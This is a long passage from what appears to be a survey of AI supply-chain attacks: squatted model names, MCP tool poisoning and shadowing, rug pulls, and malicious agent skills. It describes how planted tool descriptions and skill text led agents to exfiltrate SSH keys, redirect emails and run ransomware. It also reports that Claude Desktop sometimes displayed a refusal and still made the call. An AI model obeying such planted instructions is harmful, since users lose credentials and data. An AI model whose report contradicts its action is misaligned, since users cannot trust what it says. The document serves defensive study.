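Checking only a package's name would still not be enough for an agent. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes attackers who change a project's setup instructions so that a coding agent installs something malicious. The agents were much worse at questioning a package's source than its name, and they installed packages from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. The same models could recognise the attacks when asked to look for them. A short security prompt, combined with a program that checked the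 name, source and version before installation, closed most of the gap.

All 16 models in the 2025 study and all five in Churilov's study invented packages, so the problem clearly recurs. Slopsquatting is best described as a new variant of an old weakness, the confusion of one package name with another. It has a stronger claim to being new than dependency confusion had, but there is still little evidence of successful attacks.

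### Model names that pass to a new owner

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of an author and a title, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Only one account can use an author name at a time, but if the owner deletes that account, someone else can register the name and recreate the model's full address. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two ways this can happen.

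In the simpler case, an organisation deletes its account and its models disappear. Programs that download them start to fail, which warns developers. If an attacker then registers the deleted account's name and uploads a model under the old model's name, the programs start working again but download the attacker's model.

In the other case, users get no warning. The organisation first transfers its models to a company that has bought it. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working and nobody updates them. The organisation then deletes its old account. When an attacker registers that account name and recreates a model, the redirect stops and the old name leads to the attacker's version.

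Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues listed models whose author accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When the service deployed the model, the shell gave them access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the endpoint serving the model.

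They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, sometimes in default settings that a user might never look at. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and blocking those models from deployment. This protects Vertex AI's customers but not a developer whose own program contains an old name.

Attackers have long exploited the same weakness by buying expired internet domains and registering abandoned GitHub account names. The familiar fix of pinning a model to an exact commit in its repository works here too, because the attacker's new repository would not contain that commit and the download would fail. Copying the model to the company's own storage also works, provided that somebody checks the copy first. Google, Microsoft and the open source projects were all vulnerable because they trusted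 a name alone.

### Lookalike models

Attackers can also publish a model under a name that resembles a trusted one. Checks for lookalike names work less well for models than for packages. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) explains that a small change to a package name is suspicious, but publishers normally make small changes to model names to indicate size, version or format.

In 2026, HiddenLayer found six malicious repositories on Hugging Face, including one called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF. That looks like the name of a modified Qwen model in the GGUF format. Thousands of hobbyists legitimately publish such models, so the name's similarity to Qwen's official releases would not be a reason for suspicion.

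The loader script in those six repositories was nearly identical to the one in the fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer reported in May 2026. The fake used the name of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, under an account called Open-OSS. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

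In less than 18 hours, the fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown, but the ranking probably made the repository look safer.

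Users are more likely to avoid a lookalike model if they check the account that published it and know which account is genuine. Hugging Face lets organisations verify that they control a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 3.19% had done so, though more may have since. Lookalike models pose the same problem as lookalike packages, but one of the usual defences is weaker against them.

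### Packages written to appeal to coding agents

An attacker can choose an unclaimed name, publish a package that seems to meet a common need, and describe it so well that a coding agent picks it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign on npm that Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, calls PromptMink and attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. The campaign used 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

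The attackers put the malware in a separate package from the bait. One bait package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. It had many ordinary dependencies and a malicious one, which was described as a data validator but searched the victim's files for secrets and sent them to the attackers. When npm removed the malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day, then updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had earned.

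Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real target, because the packages came with documentation promoting how well they performed specific tasks. He found two projects that had used the packages. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had provided a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the same package to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent.

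That credit is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. It indicates that Claude helped with the change, but the developer might have asked for that package by name. The bait package Claude added was harmless on its own and brought in the malware as an indirect dependency, so a person reading the bait's source code could have made the same mistake.

People may have been targets too. Panther, another security company, describes an overlapping campaign that promoted malicious trading bots through social media and search-friendly documentation. Anyone who copied one of these projects and installed its dependencies ran the malware. Panther dates the start to 19 February 2026, about five months after the first package that Pezo found, so the two companies may define the campaign differently.

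Pezo says the underlying problem differs little from tricking human developers into using malicious packages. Conventional malware scanning also works if it covers indirect dependencies, although the attackers made this harder by moving their code into compiled files that a language model cannot easily read. The more novel risk is that attackers can test their documentation on the same model that a developer uses and rewrite it until the model recommends their package, which they couldn't do with the developer directly. It is unknown whether PromptMink's operators did this, and two adoptions are too few to show that it works better than ordinary advertising.

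## Tool servers that mislead agents or change after installation

The publisher of an MCP server can attack its users through malicious code, as with any package, or through its tool descriptions, which are part of the model's input and can influence what an agent does. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks through tool descriptions work, but it is much less clear how often real attackers use them.

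### One exchange, step by step

The user works in an application such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. The application is technically the host and runs a separate client for each server, but researchers often call the whole application a client. The application's configuration file contains a web address for each remote server and, for each local server, a command that the application runs to start the server on the user's computer.

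Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, describe the exchange that follows. Suppose a developer has connected a server with a tool called add, and asks the agent to add 21 and 21:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the parameters it accepts.
2. The client puts these descriptions into the model's context, along with its own instructions, the descriptions of all the other connected tools and the conversation so far.
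3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters, in this case add with 21 and 21.
4. The client passes the call to the server, by default after asking the user to approve it. The server returns 42, and the client gives that result to the model.

The client's own tools, such as one for reading files, are in the same list as the tools from outside servers.

### Instructions hidden in a description

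Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. In Li and Gao's example, the add tool accepts an extra text parameter called sidenote. Its description contains instructions to read the user's private SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines, and put the contents in sidenote, with a warning that the tool will otherwise fail. The model reads the key with the client's file-reading tool and calls add with 21, 21 and the key, and the server returns 42 and keeps the key.

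The agent steals the keys, using a legitimate tool and the developer's permissions. The server's own code never opens a file, so a scanner looking for code that steals keys would find nothing.

An attacker can also leave the instruction out of the tool's description and put it in the server's reply. The tool is designed to fail and return an error message that reports sidenote as missing, and the model then supplies it. The clients that Li and Gao tested did not show this message to the user.

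The main safeguard is the approval step. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Many clients have a setting that approves calls automatically, and people who leave it off may still miss the attack. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, found that Claude Desktop and Cline include every parameter in their approval dialogs, but users must scroll sideways to read long values. A stolen key can therefore be in the dialog but out of sight, and users who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to scroll through each one.

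### One server's text, another server's tool

In a shadowing attack, the description of one tool changes how the model uses another. Suppose the developer has also connected a trustworthy email server. The attacker writes in the description of the malicious add tool that the real recipient of any email is the attacker's address. When the developer asks the agent to email a colleague, the model reads all the descriptions and calls the genuine email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient.

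The agent never calls `add`, so the server that provides it plays no part after supplying the description. The email server does what the client asks. Three of the four clients in Li and Gao's study collapsed the details of each call by default, so the user saw only a message that the email had been sent successfully.

Li and Gao found a simpler fault in Cursor that also came from combining several servers' tools. When two servers each offered a tool called send_email, Cursor always ran the one from the server listed first in the configuration file, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name to prevent this mix-up, but ignored it when calling the tool. The fault closely resembles dependency confusion. The company classified it as a functional issue.

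### How often the attacks succeed in tests

Li and Gao tried tool poisoning with three models in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and with one of them in Claude Desktop. They aimed at the client's own tools, at private information such as the conversation history, and at tools from other servers, with five attempts for each combination. Averaging their results by model gives:

| Model | Instructions in the description | Instructions in an error message |
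| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 96% |

Li and Gao ran these trials to show that the attacks were feasible, and five attempts per combination are too few to give precise rates. Even so, the models differed widely. GPT-4o often ignored the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted in its visible reasoning that they looked abnormal but followed them anyway. Shadowing also worked in most combinations. Claude Desktop was the only client that sometimes blocked a suspicious call, though it occasionally displayed a refusal and still made the call.

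Huang and colleagues tested seven clients against four kinds of tool poisoning. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every client except Gemini CLI, and it was safer in some clients than in others, so most of the differences should come from the clients. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Li and Gao conclude nearly the opposite, that success depends mainly on the model. They probably disagree because they tested different clients. None of Li and Gao's four clients had a reliable check, so the outcome depended on the model, while some of the clients Huang and colleagues tested did more checking. Huang and colleagues also hardly varied the model, so their test can't show which factor matters more.

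All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be too high for current ones. The client problems don't depend on the model's age, because a dialog that hides a parameter will hide it no matter which model filled it in.

### Servers that turn hostile later

In a rug pull, a tool server behaves well until people trust it, and then its publisher, or someone who has taken it over, changes it. Reading every description before connecting the server won't reveal the later change.

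A local server usually changes through an update. Many configuration files start the server with npx and set it to fetch the latest version from npm, so restarting the client can install new code and new tool descriptions without the user choosing to update. The operator of a remote server can change its code or descriptions at any time without the user installing anything.

To keep a client's copy of the tool list current, a server can announce that the list has changed. Since the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires tool lists to include how long the client may treat them as fresh. Both signals come from the server, so a client can't use them to tell whether a change is honest. Under the March 2025 specification (copy hosted by Glama, 2025), clients should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, an exception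 that a rug pull exploits.

An outsider can also take over a server that its owner has abandoned. Most of the registries that Li and Gao studied only link to code on GitHub. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. Another 304 relied on redirects from old account names that were also free to claim. Reused model names on Hugging Face create the same weakness. Nine server owners had also accidentally included their GitHub tokens in configuration examples shown on one registry, mcp.so. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025 and could have let an attacker alter the owners' servers. When Li and Gao checked again later, they found only one token, which had expired.

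### A census of the public registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest of them eleven months old. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version, so he could compare each version with the next:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
| --- | --- |
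| Any change to the description, packages or web addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Package or address withdrawn | 15.7% |
| Remote server moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts a change as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. The term makes most of these changes sound more sinister than they appear to be. Every rewritten description counts as silent, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake, and rewritten descriptions account for most of the 40.6%. These are the registry's descriptions of whole servers, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication, which looks more like publishers tidying up a new listing than attackers waiting to gain trust.

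The 370 servers that moved to a different host while keeping their names are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but a takeover would look identical in the registry. He treats the moves as the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull. The moves may affect existing users less than he suggests, because a client with the old address in its configuration file would keep contacting the old host until someone updated the entry. New users would connect to the new host.

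The larger problem is that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains the names, descriptions or parameters of a server's tools. A publisher could insert the sidenote instruction into the `add` tool without changing the registry entry. The census therefore can't show how often the text that models read changes or becomes hostile. Kraishan recommends that the registry start recording tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server changes host. A client can also store a hash of each definition on first use and warn the user if the definition later changes.

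### Correcting the scanner's mistakes

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 of the servers for security weaknesses. His scanner looked for 31 text patterns, such as a setting that turns off authentication. Text patterns produce many false alarms, so he checked a sample of 42 findings by hand for each kind of weakness to measure the scanner's precision, the share of its findings that are real.

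The most common weakness was network exposure without authentication. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked, 30 were real, giving a precision of 0.71. Multiplying 9.57% by 30/42 gives 6.83%, or about 980 servers. He applied the same correction to the other weaknesses:

| Weakness | Flagged | Precision | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network exposure without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
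| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Excessive permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passing a user's credential to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | Not measured | Not applicable |

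Only seven of the 42 command-injection findings were real, because the scanner could recognise code that runs shell commands but could not determine whether outside text could reach it. Other studies that report a scanner's raw output may be wrong by similar amounts.

Kraishan did all the checking himself, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. If a second reviewer had rejected five more of the 42 exposure findings, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%. Even a correct finding is only a sign of risk, because a server that accepts connections without a password might be behind a firewall. The census also gives every server equal weight, although the median server had one star on GitHub and may have hardly any users. Stars are not much help in choosing a safe server. High-severity findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers, at 7.5%, but showed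 no steady pattern among the rest.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development. The comparison did not adjust for project size, which could also explain some of the link, since larger projects may change more often and give the scanner more code to flag.

The scanner found no tool poisoning, and Kraishan puts the upper limit at 0.027% of servers. That limit seems too low, because the test examined tool descriptions recovered from source code, and he recovered tools from only 4,238 of 13,051 projects. Counting only those projects gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Neither limit covers instructions worded to avoid the test's patterns, and because the scanner found no poisoning, he had no examples with which to measure the test's accuracy.

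### Why other counts differ

Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings from six registries in mid-2025, with some servers listed more than once. They used a different scanner, which looked for vulnerable code inside the tools, and reported 833 vulnerable servers. A manual check of 41 confirmed 37. They also found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Another five had descriptions instructing the model to use a second tool after the first, and their developers apparently didn't realise that this could trigger the wrong one. In one of these, an email tool's description instructed the model to mark messages as handled after listing them.

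That email tool helps explain why poisoning is hard to count. Honest developers also write descriptions that direct the model's behaviour, sometimes with the same emphatic tags attackers use. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open source servers that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. The gap between 5.5% and zero is too wide to be sampling error, so it must be due largely to what each scanner counted as poisoning.

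Infosecurity Magazine gives figures from a November 2026 report by OX Security, *Plug and Pray*, which covered 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October. They appear to suggest that poisoning is common:

| Feature | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
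| Instructions to send data out | Not given | 44% |

These are shares only of the components that OX had already flagged as suspicious. Without knowing how many components OX flagged, we can't convert the 22% into a rate for MCP servers in general, and it doesn't contradict Kraishan's zero. OX also sells software for detecting such components, and the magazine's account doesn't explain how the company confirmed its findings.

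OX found that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. This suggests that rug pulls are a minority, though OX could have missed clean versions from before July. Comparing each version with the previous one would not catch a server that was malicious from the start. OX also found that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where users cannot check which code is running.

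### Is running a local command a flaw?

A separate dispute concerns the command in a local server's configuration entry. The official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive. If the command starts an MCP server, the client connects to that server. If the command does something else, such as deleting files, the library reports an error only after the command has run.

In April 2026, OX Security called this a critical flaw in the protocol's design in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. It reported running commands on six live platforms and identifying ten vulnerable products, three of which already had patches. It also submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem in the official libraries so that every product built on them would be safe. SecurityWeek quotes the company's complaint that the present design makes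 downstream developers responsible for all of the security.

OX says Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes more of Anthropic's reply, which described running the command as an explicit part of how local servers work and called the design "a secure default". The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries built on the official ones, also declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability in their software. The Model Context Protocol project takes the same position in its security policy, which says that a user who runs a local server has already allowed its code to run and warns that the connection between client and server is not a sandbox.

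Anthropic's position is right for a developer who deliberately installs a local server, because the command is meant to start a program, just as it is when someone installs a package. The problem arises when an application lets outsiders supply the command. OX Security reports that LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, accepted server configurations from people who had not logged in. More than 900 copies were reachable from the internet. Another platform, Letta, offered only remote servers on its web page, but its backend also accepted local ones, so OX was able to run a command on Letta's computers by altering a request.

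These are cases of command injection, and the immediate mistake is in the application. But OX has a good point that the libraries gave developers no warning that a configuration field was as dangerous as a command line. It suggested that developers either give users a fixed list of commands or turn on an option that explicitly permits unsafe ones. A fixed list would work if it specified complete commands, but not if it only named permitted programs. Flowise had a list of permitted programs, and OX's researchers got around it by using a permitted program to run a forbidden command. The option would at least make the danger visible, but developers might turn it on out of habit because every ordinary local server needs a command.

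OX's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers are a poor measure of the danger, because they show how widely people use the software but not how many installations let an outsider choose the command. OX found about 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the full command and get explicit approval. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox with few privileges. OX found a way round the approval in Windsurf, a code editor whose agent could edit its own MCP configuration. A prompt injection on a malicious website led the agent to add a new server to the configuration, and Windsurf ran the server's command as usual, without another click.

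### What is new about tool servers

In *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (2026), Badlani, a security specialist at Figma, and Bansal, a security engineering manager at Webflow, compare today's MCP marketplaces with npm in about 2011. npm introduced optional two-factor login in 2017, required it for leading packages in 2022 and offered verifiable build records to everyone in 2023. Badlani and Bansal argue that agents face the same kind of risk without any of these controls.

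Abandoned accounts, unreviewed listings and exposed servers are not new problems. Rug pulls, in which a tool changes after installation, work much like malicious package updates. They are harder to detect because there is no record of tool definitions, but a registry could keep one with methods that package registries already use. Letting an outsider supply a launch command is ordinary command injection, even if many AI products allow it.

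Tool poisoning and shadowing don't fit the comparison as well. Both are forms of prompt injection, which MITRE already lists as a weakness, though its entry may not cover text from third parties. Sandboxing, the standard remedy for an untrusted program, does little to stop these attacks, because the agent reads the key or sends the email using tools outside the sandbox. The case for a new root cause is stronger for shadowing. A software library can interfere with another only once its code is running, but one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool even if the first tool is never called.

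Some older precautions still help, such as refusing servers from unknown publishers or keeping them out of any session with access to email and private files. These precautions give up some of the convenience of connecting many tools to one agent, and they don't help if a trusted server becomes malicious.

The weakness appears in clients from several companies and with models from at least three developers. There is much less evidence of attacks. Neither Kraishan nor Li and Gao identified a server whose tool descriptions were clearly part of a real attack, and OX's flagged servers are hard to assess from percentages alone.

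## Malicious agent skills and instruction files

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in text that should only describe a tool. Skills and instruction files are meant to contain instructions, so a malicious instruction doesn't look out of place. A reader can recognise it only by working out what the agent would do if it followed it.

### What a skill contains and what it can reach

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, give the example of a skill for reviewing code. Its header lists a name, a description, phrases that should activate the skill, and two permissions: reading files and running shell commands. The instructions below the header direct the agent to read the project's source files, run a script called analyze.py on each one and write a report. Skills can also include further documents, and each part takes effect at a different time:

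| Part | When it takes effect | What it can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header | At the start of every session | Nothing directly, but its text joins the model's standing instructions |
| Main instructions | When the agent decides that a task matches the description | Any tool the agent may use |
| Further documents | When the instructions refer the agent to them | Any tool the agent may use |
| Scripts | When the agent runs them | Anything the user's account can reach |

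The permissions in a skill's header offer little protection. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges. Unit 42 similarly says that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority. A calculator skill can therefore usually read the user's SSH keys.

Users approve a whole skill based on its description, and the agent may not ask for approval again. Liu, Wang and colleagues call the difference between what users approve and what the skill does the "consent gap". They cite a December 2025 demonstration by Cato CTRL, a security research team, in which a skill described as a GIF creator downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware.

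### Attacks in code, in text or across both

The most familiar kind of attack puts malicious code in a script. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called math-calculator whose calculation script opens a reverse shell. The code is almost identical to that of a malicious PyPI package, apart from the attacker's address. The package opened the shell during installation, whereas the skill opens it when the agent does a calculation.

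A skill's text alone can do as much damage as a malicious script. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a skill that gives advice on Python projects hides a ransomware attack. One guideline, presented as a data-security procedure, instructs the agent to lock the user's documents and databases in password-protected archives, send the passwords to a server and delete the originals. The agent writes most of the code itself, so a malware scanner has little to examine beforehand.

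An attacker can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its script so that neither looks hostile alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, found a skill for editing PowerPoint files. After the ordinary editing steps, its instructions require the agent to run a backup script on the finished presentation. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed web address. Backing up a file is sensible, and many legitimate scripts upload files. A reviewer would have to trace the presentation from the instructions to the script, and then check who owns the server. The skill closely resembles a test case in *SKILL-INJECT*, so it may be the work of researchers rather than criminals.

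Defences that separate instructions from data don't suit skills, because a skill's text is meant as instructions. Other defences fix the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, but Schmotz and colleagues point out that a skill often has to change the plan to work. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) also concludes that neither kind of defence transfers to skills.

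### How many skills are malicious

Two studies of the same two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, give very different impressions of the danger. In one, Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found at least one weakness in 26.1% of them. They counted deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that are only potentially dangerous, such as a dependency without a fixed version. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

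A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills and tried to find which were actually malicious. They used text patterns and a language model to flag 4,287 skills, then ran each one several times in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools such as password managers.

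The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a lower limit, because each test lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions, which suggests about 80 more among all the suspects. Another 93.2% contained triggers that did not fire during the test, so the test can't show whether those skills are malicious. Even if all 4,287 suspects were malicious, they would be only 4.4% of the collection.

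The sandbox results also cast doubt on the earlier study's claim that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent, because that figure is more than thirty times the confirmed rate.

Headlines sometimes confuse the two measures. Snyk (2026), a security company, announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" in a study of 3,984 skills. As Zhao and colleagues report the results, 1,467 skills had some security issue and only 76 carried confirmed malicious payloads. They also cite an early audit by the security company Koi of ClawHub, the official registry for an open source personal assistant called OpenClaw. The confirmed or reported counts are:

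| Source | Registries | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, skills.sh, ClawHub | About 134,000 | 131 | 0.1% |

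Koi's high figure comes from ClawHub when the registry was young and had just received a burst of malicious uploads. ClawHub was more than twenty times as large when Zhao and colleagues examined it. Etteib and colleagues' figure is probably too low, because they looked mainly for malicious text and reviewed only the skills that scored above a strict threshold. The best estimate for a typical public registry seems to be around 1% or less, but the risk to users depends on which skills they install.

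### The ClawHub campaign

OpenSourceMalware found that attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and their documentation persuaded users to run commands that installed password-stealing malware on Macs and Windows computers. All the skills used the same control server.

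ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares the method to ClickFix, in which a web page tricks visitors into running a malicious command to fix a fake problem. Another skill was disguised as ClawHub's own command-line tool. The original disappeared from the registry on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reported that a variant called clawdhub1 was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

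Guo and colleagues later collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including some that remained only in old versions of projects. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. The skill is advertised as doing something useful but first requires the user or agent to install another program, which is the malware. Two accounts published 81% of the collection. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of these skills are ordinary supply-chain abuse delivered through a new format.

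That conclusion is compatible with the finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues that most weaknesses in their 157 malicious skills were in SKILL.md (84.2%) and few were in executable code (8.5%), because an instruction to download malware is part of the text even when the malware itself is conventional. One actor was also responsible for 54.1% of their sample, through skills that imitated well-known brands.

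Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's identity, session or instructions. Guo and colleagues describe three types:

- A skill called project-init added a command to Claude Code's settings that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never used the skill again.
- Two skills redefined the agent's purpose. A script in one rewrote the agent's prompt so that it would serve the attacker's project, collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them.
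- A skill for building mobile apps began with a "system override" that forbade the agent to explain what it was doing and made it act only by running commands.

Guo and colleagues argue that none of these targets has a counterpart in package malware. Their claim is hard to accept for project-init, because malware has long added itself to the programs a computer runs at startup. It is more convincing for the skills that changed an agent's goals, since an ordinary program has no stated purpose that an attacker can rewrite in a sentence.

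The 1.7% may also understate how common such attacks are. The researchers started from published security reports and looked for related skills, so they were more likely to find the kinds of attack that security companies already recognise. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 16 (10.2%) tried to override the agent's instructions without downloading a malicious script.

### Clones that turned malicious on skills.sh

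A later campaign was designed to look more legitimate. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how someone copied the skills of Paperclip, an AI tool whose real GitHub account is paperclipai, and published them under the name getpaperclipai. The skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, on 5 July 2026 and were at that point exact, harmless copies.

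On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the project. The skills were already on the registry's trending list that day, with 46,600 installs across six of them. They kept the same names, so the malicious version inherited the clean version's reputation.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some did so through another skill. A reviewer who read only the main file would have missed the attack. The guide presented its installation method as the only supported one and warned against the genuine npm package. It instructed the agent to download a program, run it and delete it. The program searched more than a hundred locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets.

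By 2 August, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family, but this total doesn't measure the number of victims. Zenity Labs notes that the same user can count more than once, and several of the skills had nearly identical totals of almost 300,000, which suggests that people or automated systems often installed the set together. Some installs came before 11 July, and a malicious skill did no harm until an agent followed the setup guide, which an unknown number did.

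The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July. Security researchers detected one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. One campaign isn't enough to compare the registries fairly, but the packages contained the password-stealing code itself, which a scanner could find, while the skills contained only a command to fetch it. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Users who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

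### How often agents follow malicious skills

Schmotz and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used them. Some attacks, such as deleting the whole file system, were so obviously harmful that no agent should carry them out. The table gives the success rate of these obvious attacks in a single run, and the share that succeeded at least once in five runs that varied the skill, the task and the position of the instructions in the file.

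| Model | One run | At least once in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

The two columns use different sets of attacks, so small differences between them mean little. Larger models were not consistently safer. In single runs, Haiku did better than both larger Claude models, although Opus did slightly better than Haiku over five runs. All eight models date from about late 2025, so models a year newer could have lower rates. A determined attacker could achieve higher rates by tailoring attacks to a particular model, which the researchers did not do.

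Other attacks used instructions that are harmful only in some contexts. For example, uploading every edited presentation to an outside server is a leak unless the company has approved that server for backups. With no policy to guide them, the agents carried out between 41% and 79% of these instructions, though some of that behaviour is reasonable.

A policy prohibiting the action helped, but three models still obeyed an average of 26.1% of the planted instructions. The average rose to 43.7% when the attacker also controlled one sentence in the skill's header, which the agent reads before it starts the task.

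Putting the malicious part in a script also raised the attack success rate, from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous attacks and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it.

### Why scanners struggle with text

The malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected were so alike that a scanner could do well by recognising one campaign. The researchers therefore had a language model generate 3,214 more, covering a wider range of attacks, and checked each one by running it with a coding agent in a sandbox. They kept text attacks even when the agent recognised and refused them, so some of the generated skills would not have harmed anyone.

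They then tested scanners designed for skills. The table below shows detection rates for the generated skills and, in the last column, false alarms among 4,000 popular skills they treated as harmless.

| Scanner | Code attacks | Text attacks | Split attacks | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 937 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 620 |
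| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 1,465 |
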